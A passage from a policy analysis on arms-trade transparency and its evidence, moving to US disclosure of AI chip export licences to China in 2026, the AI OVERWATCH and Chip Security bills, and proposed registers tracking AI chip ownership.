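But if an entry reveals too little to help an attacker, it may not reassure a rival either. Corvia can't tell from Belmark's imports whether Belmark is also making more arms at home, and because a register sets no limits, Corvia can't use it to catch Belmark breaking one. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will reveal any information it benefits from revealing, with or without an agreement. If that is right, a voluntary register mostly collects figures that governments had little reason to hide. The assumption is probably too strong, because a yearly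 request and a standard form can prompt governments to publish figures they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to release. There seems to be no statistical study of whether such figures have changed what rival states believed or bought.

A state can ease the trade-off by giving the detailed information to a third party, which tells the other side only whether the state has complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency works somewhat like this. But both sides have to trust the third party, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits in Iraq to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

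### Exports to repressive governments

Researchers have studied harmful sales more often. They usually score how badly each of an exporter's possible buyers treats its own people each year, then check whether buyers with worse scores get fewer weapons. They adjust for other influences on sales, such as the buyer's wealth.

Johnson and Willardson, in *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, applied this approach to the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 1976 to 2009. They used a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a larger transfer, and ran it separately for each exporter and type of weapon. They expected democracies to hold back the weapons most useful for repression. Their review of earlier studies includes Blanton on the United States, Perkins and Neumayer on the same four exporters, and Platte and Leuffen on Germany. The findings disagree:

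| Study | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blanton | 1991–2002 | Abuses made an American sale less likely, but didn't affect its size |
| Perkins and Neumayer | 1992–2004 | Abuses didn't make a sale less likely, and the United States sold more to abusers |
| Platte and Leuffen | After German reunification | Abuses went with more sales and larger ones |
| Johnson and Willardson | 1976–2009 | No effect, except that abusers were less likely to get American land weapons |

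Blanton used official American sales data, while Perkins and Neumayer used SIPRI's estimates. This difference may explain why they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same country in almost the same years.

The United States also notifies Congress of large sales in advance, which might help explain the exception for American land weapons. But Johnson and Willardson can't compare sales before and after this system began, because it started in 1974, two years before their data begin. Human rights policy could also have played a part, since American law tells officials to consider human rights and President Jimmy Carter emphasized this from 1977.

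European exporters should be a better test, since the EU adopted a code of conduct in 1998 and a joint public report at about the same time. Erickson (2008), in *Normative power and EU arms transfer policy*, compared EU members' exports from 1990 to 2004 with their customers' records on human rights, conflict and democracy. She concluded that any explanation had to include both the EU's principles and its members' material interests. Her 2013 article reported results up to 2010 for the nine largest EU exporters. For a short time in the early 2000s, these countries sent small arms more often to the governments with the best human rights records than to those with the worst, but the pattern then reversed. Not all the yearly estimates behind these small arms results are statistically significant. Governments with "bad" records consistently received more major weapons than those with the best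 records, while there was no significant difference for those with "very bad" records.

The restraint of the early 2000s ended while the joint reports continued, which suggests that publication did not cause it. The code itself may have had some effect. Bromley and Brzoska also examined export data and found that only some of the code's principles influenced sales, with little sign that members' policies were converging.

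The code did little to restrain EU arms sales to Libya once that market opened. According to *Normative power and organized hypocrisy*, which traces EU exports there from 2005 to 2010, governments knew the risks and sold military equipment anyway, comprehensively violating their own principles.

Countries with stricter export laws tend to sell less to repressive governments. In Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights*, the share of arms exports going to countries rated "not free" in the 2010s ranges from 26 per cent for Germany to 57 per cent for Britain. But the share had risen since the 1990s in every country analysed, and public opposition to such sales may explain both the strict laws and the lower sales.

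### When publicity leads to a scandal

Erickson's book *Dangerous Trade* explains why governments promise restraint and then sell much as before. She examined 22 of the largest arms exporters from 1981 to 2010 and conducted 67 interviews, mostly in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The worst human rights abusers seemed to receive a smaller share of small arms in the mid-2000s, but this result disappeared when she ran regressions over a moving window of years. She argues that governments sign agreements to look responsible to other governments, and keep their promises mainly when breaking them would cause a scandal at home. Such scandals depend on public information about sales and on active campaign groups to use it.

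If she is right, a register in a country with no campaigners will change few sales, and studies that average over many countries could miss a real effect in a few of them. Joshua Busby points out weaknesses in the book's evidence in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017), a set of reviews. He wants clearer rules for rating a country's transparency or campaigning as high or low. Only five of the interviews concerned the United States, the largest exporter, compared with 18 for Belgium. He also suggests that a change of government might explain some of the shifts, since Britain's Labour Party was more receptive to human rights concerns when it took office.

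Recent events fit Erickson's argument fairly well. The Stimson Center reports that campaigning against the Dutch government stopped exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel, and that Canada, Spain and Italy stopped issuing new export licences for Israel after public pressure. These cases show that public anger can affect sales, but the war in Gaza was receiving heavy news coverage, so they don't show whether annual reports contributed.

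### Restrained states may join first

Good estimates of the Arms Trade Treaty's effect on sales are hard to find. GCSP, a research and training centre in Geneva, studied how members carry out the treaty's rules on prohibited and risky exports. It found that exporting members have similar or nearly identical criteria for judging whether a buyer might use weapons for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The study examined laws and procedures rather than decisions on particular sales, so it can't show whether those criteria stopped any sales.

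A simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading, because governments that already avoid repressive buyers lose little by joining. In this invented example, the figures are the share of each group's arms exports that goes to repressive governments:

| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| States that join | 10% | 8% |
| States that stay out | 30% | 28% |

The members' share was 20 percentage points lower than the non-members' both before and after the treaty, and both groups' shares fell by two points. The figures therefore show no effect from the treaty, although its supporters could cite the post-treaty gap in the second column as evidence of success.

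According to an article in the Indian newspaper Udayavani, non-members of the treaty make more than 60 per cent of the world's arms exports, and EU members and Britain were already under stricter rules than the treaty's. That leaves few large exporters whose behaviour the treaty could have changed.

China, which joined in 2020, is one of them. Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, argue that it joined to win praise and never meant to change its behaviour. Their employer, the Heritage Foundation, opposes the treaty, but their explanation resembles Erickson's account of why democracies join. Even if they are right, the case is not evidence about the effects of public reporting, because China has filed only restricted reports under the treaty.

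States that join for their reputation would distort the comparison in the other direction. If enough governments sign without intending to change, members on average look no better than non-members, even if joining improves the conduct of the sincere ones.

### Traced weapons and missing trades

Instead of comparing totals, some researchers trace individual weapons. They record the markings and serial number of a captured rifle, ask the manufacturer or exporting government who bought it, and then ask the buyer where it went. Conflict Armament Research, a British tracing organisation, reported in 2017 that some of Islamic State's weapons had come from eastern European factories through the United States and Saudi Arabia. Both governments had apparently supplied the weapons to Syrian rebels, although the terms of sale barred them from doing so.

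Tracing weapons by serial number proves diversion in particular cases, which comparing totals can't do. It depends on factory and licensing records, because states aren't asked to report serial numbers to the UN Register or under the Arms Trade Treaty. Tracing can't show what share of all exports is diverted, since investigators see only weapons recovered in places they can reach.

*Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann, 2019) uses statistics to look for sales missing from the records. It covers 59 countries that accounted for 73 to 91 per cent of the recorded trade in small arms and ammunition each year from 1992 to 2014. For each possible pair of exporter and importer, it estimates how likely a sale was from factors such as distance, earlier sales and trade in civilian guns. It then identifies the pairs for which a sale looked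 likely but none was recorded.

To test the method, the researchers invented networks of 20 countries, hid one in ten of the possible trades and tried to find them. They repeated this 100 times. In half the runs they found at least 95 per cent of the hidden trades, and they never found less than 74 per cent. In a typical run, about a quarter of the trades they flagged as hidden were false alarms.

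Hidden trades would be harder to detect in real records. The invented trades in the test followed the same equations that the method assumes, and Lebacher and colleagues chose at random which ones to hide. If a government has concealed its sales to one client for 20 years, the records contain no earlier sales to that client, and these are an important clue. Hidden trades also made up about 13 per cent of the blank entries in the test. If the true share were 1 per cent and the error rates stayed about the same, roughly five out of six flagged trades would be false alarms.

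In the real data, Russia and Turkey ranked highest for possible missing trades. Brazil, Israel and China also scored high, as did several western European countries, including Belgium, Sweden and France. Four pairs of countries looked suspicious in 21 of the 22 years studied. Lebacher and colleagues claim only that sales may have gone unreported, since two countries may also have no recorded trade by chance or because of some feature of their history. Even a proven unreported sale needn't involve diversion, because the exporting government may have approved it without reporting it.

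### A study that could isolate reporting

None of these studies of exports separates the effect of publishing sales from that of the licensing rules that accompany it. The EU introduced a code and a joint report together, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires members both to report and to assess risky exports. The studies also do not separate either effect from governments' willingness to adopt such rules.

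Some members of the treaty have switched between public and restricted reports, presumably without changing their export laws at the same time. This creates something close to a natural experiment on whether public reporting affects sales. If a switch only reflected a change of staff, it was unrelated to the government's attitude toward repressive regimes. A researcher could compare these countries' sales to repressive governments before and after the switch, using members whose reporting stayed the same as a control group. The sales figures would have to come from a source such as SIPRI, so that a change in reporting isn't mistaken for a change in sales. The sample would be small, and it would shrink further after excluding countries that kept publishing the same figures through the UN Register or a national report, because their sales remained public.

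A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. If EU members reported their arms licences for all destinations to the Commission every three months, it could publish the figures for a randomly chosen half of the destinations at once and hold back the rest for two years. The same governments would apply the same rules to both halves. Researchers with confidential access to all the data could then compare how many licences members granted, refused and cancelled for repressive buyers in each half. They would need to name those buyers and outcomes in advance.

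This design would measure the effect of prompt publication compared with late publication, since ministers would know that everything would eventually be published. There may also be too few repressive buyers to detect a small effect. EU governments might refuse to take part, but they would have little reason to object to the cost, because their licensing offices already hold the data.

To test whether mismatched reports are a sign of diversion, investigators could draw 100 register entries that match the importer's report and 100 that don't, then examine the shipping papers and look for the weapons. If they found diversion in six of the mismatched entries and five of the matching ones, a mismatch would be nearly useless as a warning. If they found it in 20 of the mismatched entries and two of the matching ones, governments would have a good reason to follow up every mismatch they could.

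## Disclosure of AI chip export licences in the United States

Investigators could run that last test only with records that governments normally keep secret. On 19 November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives published some records of this kind, covering requests to sell AI chips (the processors used to train and run AI models) to buyers in China, and the US government's decisions on those requests. The release was unusual because outsiders can rarely read American dual-use licences buyer by buyer. Its effects are hard to isolate, though, because it came three weeks into a scandal and 16 days after an election.

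### Who may see a licence

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. The application names the customer and the quantity, which would be useful to competitors. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts this information from public disclosure but lets the congressional committees responsible for export controls request it. A committee can publish what it receives if secrecy would be contrary to the national interest (Freedom Bunker, *Revealed*, 2026), a test loose enough for a determined majority to meet.

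The House Foreign Affairs Committee had used this power at least twice before. In October 2021 it voted to release figures on two blacklisted Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Over about six months BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. The Commerce Department complained that an "arbitrary snapshot" would politicise licensing and mislead the public. The complaint had some merit because, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, exporters use only about half of all licences, and 201 of these 301 did not authorise sensitive items.

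The committee's second release, in 2023, covered blacklisted Chinese companies more generally. Of the 242 applications BIS decided in the first quarter of 2022, it approved 192, refused 19 and returned 31 without action, according to The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023). BIS said that exporters tend to apply when they expect approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that officials are lax. The EU's refusal figures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

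### A yearly report for two committees

Both releases depended on a committee member who wanted the data. Public Law 119-34, which took effect on 19 August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to send Congress a licensing report every year. Under the U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), as the law is called, each application in the report must show:

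- the applicant
- the item and its control code
- the end user and its location
- an estimated value
- the date of the application and the decision

The department must also report the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which officials verify what a buyer is doing with the goods. The law doesn't require it to report the number of items or whether the exporter delivered them. A committee could therefore learn that BIS had approved $2 billion of chips for a buyer, but not how many chips that was or whether any had arrived.

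The report covers only buyers in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, that are also on either the Entity List, which is BIS's main blacklist, or BIS's list of military end users. It doesn't cover buyers that appear only on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, so it could leave out some of the buyers that caused the most alarm in November 2026.

Only the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee receive the report. The law exempts everything except the overall statistics from public disclosure, and doesn't require the department to publish even those. The department must also leave out of the report anything that could jeopardise an investigation, which might include the most suspicious buyers.

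The department's first report was due by 19 August 2026, but whether the department sent it is unconfirmed. The November release doesn't settle this, because its figures stop in May and include buyers the law may not cover.

### What the committee released in November 2026

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge applications for the H200 and the MI325X, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, case by case.

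The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the results. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The exact figure was 879,868, on 21 applications, between December 2025 and 11 May 2026. The table combines the committee's totals with the quantities that Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, took from the documents:

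| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 358,000 |

Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and the same number from AMD. The figure is the same for Alibaba and for AMD's sales to DiDi, so BIS may have capped how many chips each seller could export to one customer. That would fit Nvidia's statement that it had licences only for "limited volumes".

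Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks. The records show that BIS approved sales to companies the Pentagon links to China's army, but not that it ignored a warning in every case, since the Pentagon may have listed some of the four after BIS approved the sales.

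The documents also gave investigators the names of two companies to check, Maginfra and New Matrix, which appeared in Nvidia's applications. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, called them fronts for smuggling. Reporters for *The New York Times* found empty offices at both addresses that month, as well as ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. The empty offices are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that anyone diverted chips. Mast himself spoke of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales through the two companies.

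### Approved, not shipped

The documents give the status of the large orders that Mathur describes as approved but not shipped, but that information was six months old when the committee published them. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* provides some later information. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but that Nvidia had delivered none. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

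Nvidia responded to the release by saying that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China" (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*). This implies that it had shipped some. If Kessler and Nvidia are right, only a small fraction of the approved H200s have been delivered. No published figure confirms this, and Nvidia's statement doesn't cover AMD's chips.

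Even as a record of decisions, the release is incomplete. About 2.5 million of the requested chips had no approval by 11 May. BIS may have refused them or still been considering them. The requests may also count some demand twice. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, had approval for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. It may have wanted all of them, or planned to compare prices and buy from one supplier.

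Chinese companies can also get access to chips that do not appear in any of these licences. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres outside China that held restricted chips. A complete list of licences for China would not have shown either route.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

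Mast had already proposed notifying Congress of such licences before BIS grants them. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump allowed H200 sales to China. It adapts the notice that Congress gets before large arms sales. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Act that Mast offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026.

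The bill covers chips for data centres and sorts them mainly by a score called total processing performance. To get the score, multiply the trillions of operations that a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores at least 4,800 needs a notice to Congress, and one that scores at least 21,000 is banned. Any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 is banned from 4,800 upwards:

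| Chip | Approximate score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200, from the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 | Banned |
| Invented chip, first sold in 2027 | 10,000 | Banned |

The last row looks odd because the invented chip is weaker than the H200. The rule is meant to stop companies from designing new chips just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, an earlier chip for China. Other tests, based on processing power per unit of chip area and on the speed of memory and connections, also cover some chips with lower scores.

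The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designates. The rules also apply to a buyer elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. They would therefore cover a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent, but not an independent Singapore company that secretly resold chips to Tencent.

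At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed licence, with the quantity, the end user and all the conditions. It would have to certify that:

- verifiable safeguards ensure that the end user has not helped, does not help and will not help the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber forces, and the US government has no information to the contrary
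- the sale will not harm the American defence industry, including the supply of chips to American buyers
- the sale will not reduce the US lead in installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security

BIS could hardly sign the first statement for Tencent while the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Taken literally, the third statement would rule out almost any sale, since every chip that goes to China narrows the American lead a little. These certifications might restrain BIS more than a vote in Congress would. But the clause names only the committees to check them, and an administration determined to sell could sign them anyway.

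As with arms sales, Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. It would have to do so within the 30 days. If a notice arrives between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away, BIS must wait 60 days, but the clause on joint resolutions still gives Congress only 30.

As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) also adopted the fast procedure that lets one senator force a vote on an arms sale. The June version's clause on joint resolutions no longer includes it. If the final law also omits it, Senate leaders could ignore a resolution, and opponents of a chip export would lose the kind of recorded vote that has been the main tool of opponents of arms sales to Israel.

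The June version would also cancel all existing licences for covered chips, including any unused part of the 879,868. BIS would refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. The bill sets no deadline for that strategy, but an administration that wanted to allow chip sales would have a reason to write it quickly.

### The defence bill

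The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) sponsored a companion bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). By mid-July Banks had added it to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

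MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and that the House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July. Leaders of both chambers then had to agree on a common text.

Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that negotiators had agreed to include the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the day before. The agreement also covered the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act on chip-making equipment. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", so the June version is a reasonable guide to the final text but can't be relied on.

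Accounts of the ban on the most advanced chips already differ. Eastland says it would last at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call it permanent. The ban in the June version has no end date, but BIS could start changing the technical limits that define it 24 months after the administration submits its strategy. Both accounts could be right if the final text shortens that wait to 18 months.

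Including the bill in the defence package also makes a veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the package because he wants its military spending.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters say that advanced chips are the main thing China's AI industry lacks. FDD Action, an advocacy group, calls the American lead in these chips critical to national security in its endorsement, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) quotes Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, calling the shortage China's "central bottleneck". Khawam reports that BIS's January rule allowed sales equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice the computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.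 Supporters say decisions of that size shouldn't rest with one department and the companies that lobby it.

Some critics of the sales think notice is too weak a remedy. McGuire argues that no policy of allowing AI chip exports to China can be both enforceable and safe, and that the US should ban them all. If he is right, a 30-day review would let Congress see the sales but not stop them. Khawam leans the other way and sees a strong case for notice even for the newest chips, because a process can adapt as technology changes. Notice could also allow an administration to quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked.

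But he doubts this would happen under Trump. The chip bill has no equivalent of the confidential review that precedes formal notice of an arms sale. Such a review would have to develop through cooperation, but David Sacks, while serving as Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority.

Delay is the weakest of the industry's objections. Nvidia says its H200 licences took more than half a year to get, so another 30 days would add about a sixth to the wait. The freeze on new licences and the cancellation of old ones would hurt Nvidia much more than the delay.

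On the argument about lost markets, Sacks held that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to develop their own. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

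The satellite rules also applied to sales to friendly countries, which gave buyers there a reason to choose other suppliers too. The chip bill targets a few adversaries, and it would exempt trusted American cloud companies from some licences when they install chips in most other countries. Huawei's growth isn't clear evidence either, because Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid the H20 and to pause their H200 orders. Beijing therefore closed some of the market that Nvidia lost. A senior figure in China's chip industry association said in January that imports would not weaken the country's determination to develop its own chips. He had an interest in saying so, but his statement fits what Beijing did.

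Exporters also worry about confidentiality. Under the June version, a joint resolution can reveal only the type and number of chips and the buyer's name, but a rival could still learn how much one customer planned to order. If nobody introduces a resolution, the public might learn nothing, because the notices go to two committees and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them. Khawam expects the notices to bring decisions into public view, as they do for arms sales, but that would depend on what committee members chose to reveal.

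### Scandal, election or disclosure

The licence release coincided with several other events that could explain the success of the bill:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | *The New York Times* links Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese agent |
| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in both chambers |
| 7 November | The *Times* reports that BIS approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or assemblers |
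| 9 November | The House Democratic leader and the bill's Senate sponsors call for keeping it in the defence bill |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese rental of chips abroad |
| 19 November | The committee releases the licence records |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang after Trump lobbies its board |
| 3 December | Scott approves the bill's inclusion |

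The suspected agent was Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry calls the espionage claims unfounded.

The release came too late to have got the bill through Mast's committee in January or into the Senate's defence bill by July. It came three days after the rule on renting chips, and also after the calls of 9 November, which The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) connected to the election and the Nvidia scandal. Nvidia's answer to the release shows that the company had already stopped shipping H200s, though it may have done so partly because it expected bad publicity.

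Provisions in the Senate's version could still be dropped from the final defence bill. In 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later a similar coalition of sponsors succeeded. The release could have helped in those last two weeks by giving members exact figures for Tencent and Alibaba. But the *Times* had already reported on many of the approved companies, so the release mainly added quantities and official confirmation.

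The scandal better explains the timing because it weakened the company that had led the lobbying in 2025. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* also argues that the election gave Republicans a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. The scandal may also have prompted the release, since the figures stop in May but the committee didn't publish them until a week after Huang resigned.

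The earlier releases suggest that publishing licence figures alone brings change slowly, if at all. The 2021 figures covered licences worth more than $100 billion and angered many legislators, but Congress didn't require regular reports until 2025. The comparison is loose because the earlier figures mixed sensitive and ordinary goods, and the public paid less attention to chips then.

A better test would compare how BIS treats individual buyers. The committee drew attention to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but much less to ByteDance and DiDi, with about 250,000 chips between them. If publicity matters, we would expect BIS to cancel or refuse more licences for the first group than for the second. Researchers would need to allow for the Pentagon's list, which might have the same effect without any publicity. If the final law cancels every existing licence, as the June version would, only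 decisions on new applications could provide evidence.

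## Registers of who owns AI chips and where they are

New licence decisions would show which buyers BIS trusts, but not where the chips go after approval. An AI chip stays useful for years and may change hands several times. Researchers have proposed registers that would track each chip from manufacture to disposal, mainly to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills negotiators have agreed to include in the annual defence bill, could lead the Commerce Department to keep such a register. Since November 2026, BIS has also required monthly reports on some chip shipments.

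### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in about three months. At $40,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is roughly 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 70,000 to 100,000 a year if the pace held.

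The two figures are compatible, but both are more than a year old and depend on the deals that came to light. A single case could change the estimates. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. At the same prices, that money would buy 200,000 to 300,000 chips. If Megaspeed diverted half of them, it alone would have roughly matched the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

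A register would replace some of this guesswork with counting, because auditors could list the chips that their registered owners can't produce.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip register would work much like a car register. The maker gives each chip a serial number and enters it before the first sale, and later holders report what happens to it. The life of one invented chip might look like this:

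| Event | Who reports it | Registered holder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maker finishes the chip | Maker | Maker |
| Sale to a server builder in Ardonia | Both companies | Server builder |
| Sale to a data centre in Belmark | Both companies | Data centre |
| Resale to a trading company in Corvia | Data centre at once, trading company a week later | Data centre for that week, then trading company |
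| Chip fails and a recycler shreds it | Trading company and recycler | Nobody |

Both the seller and the buyer have to confirm a sale because either could lie about it. If only the seller had to confirm, the data centre could send its chips to a smuggler and report that it had sold them to the trading company. A company could also hide who really had the chips by claiming to have received them, if only the buyer had to confirm. When the register requires both confirmations, the data centre remains responsible for the chips until someone accepts them.

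This is a mirror comparison at each sale. It should work better than comparing arms or chemical reports, because a serial number shows whether two entries describe the same item. It doesn't help if one smuggler controls both companies, since a front company will confirm its purchases. Buyers would therefore have to name their real owners, and inspectors would have to visit some buyers.

Smugglers can also copy a serial number. A stronger method is to build a secret key into each chip. The register's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its own key could have produced. A separate security chip costs less than a dollar, but the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor so that nobody could swap it out. The signature proves that the chip exists and is running, but not where it is.

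A smuggler could also evade the register by falsely reporting chips as lost, for example by claiming that 500 had burned in a warehouse fire. Because each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, honest owners rarely lose many, so a large reported loss would justify an inspection.

### Who would keep the register and who could read it

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats a directory of chip owners as part of a system for checking that nobody trains a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and inspectors would read the snapshots from a sample of chips. They would need the directory to draw the sample, because a developer could otherwise use chips the inspectors didn't know about.

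*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report by the research group Convergence Analysis from before the 2024 US election, proposes a register run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Manufacturers would register the chips they make, and owners would report transfers. The group left out on-chip security features, which it considered hard to build and easy to bypass. It thought registration by manufacturers would be simple to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. Tracking transfers between two foreign companies would be harder and would require the United States to extend its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some foreign goods made with American technology.

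Another proposal would have an international non-profit body run the register. Buyers and sellers would report each transfer within about a week, and cloud companies would report rentals. To encourage accurate entries, the chip's designer might pay a deposit of 5 per cent of the price, and the register would return the deposit to later owners over five years. On a $40,000 chip, the owner would receive $400 a year and could lose some of it if a spot check found a false entry. The scheme could start without a treaty if the few companies that design these chips agreed to pay the deposits.

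Grunewald and Fist asked for much less. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*, they wanted companies to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location in a deal with a foreign element. The notice would be due within a month of the transaction's start, so the chips might arrive before BIS heard about them. The category they chose covers servers, which often hold eight chips each, so a company could move 100 servers with 800 chips without notifying BIS. A smuggler could also split a larger order to stay under the limit.

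The readers differ as much as the contents:

| Proposal | Keeper | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A government or an international inspectorate | The inspectors |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | US officials |
| International non-profit | The non-profit | Everyone, by default |
| Grunewald and Fist | BIS | BIS |

The proposed register would be fully public by default, so journalists could check whether the registered owners' offices are empty, as they did with the buyers in Nvidia's licence applications. It would also show every company's rivals how much computing power the company has. Companies would be much more likely to accept a narrower option in the proposal, which limits access to a group such as member governments or approved researchers.

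### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)), by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga offered another version for the House defence bill in June. The text changed in ways that matter for a register:

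| Version | Location checks due | Report of suspected diversion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Within 180 days | Required |
| March 2026 | Within a year | Required |
| June 2026 | Within a year | The department may require it |

The first row comes from Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly after getting credible information about a diversion. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), had a broader trigger. A company would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, and would also have to report tampering. The June version keeps this trigger but says that the final rule "may include" the reporting duty, where the March version said "includes".

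The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives accepts several kinds of check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- periodic statements by a reliable company, normally an American one that controls the chips, that none are missing
- electronic signals that show roughly where a chip is

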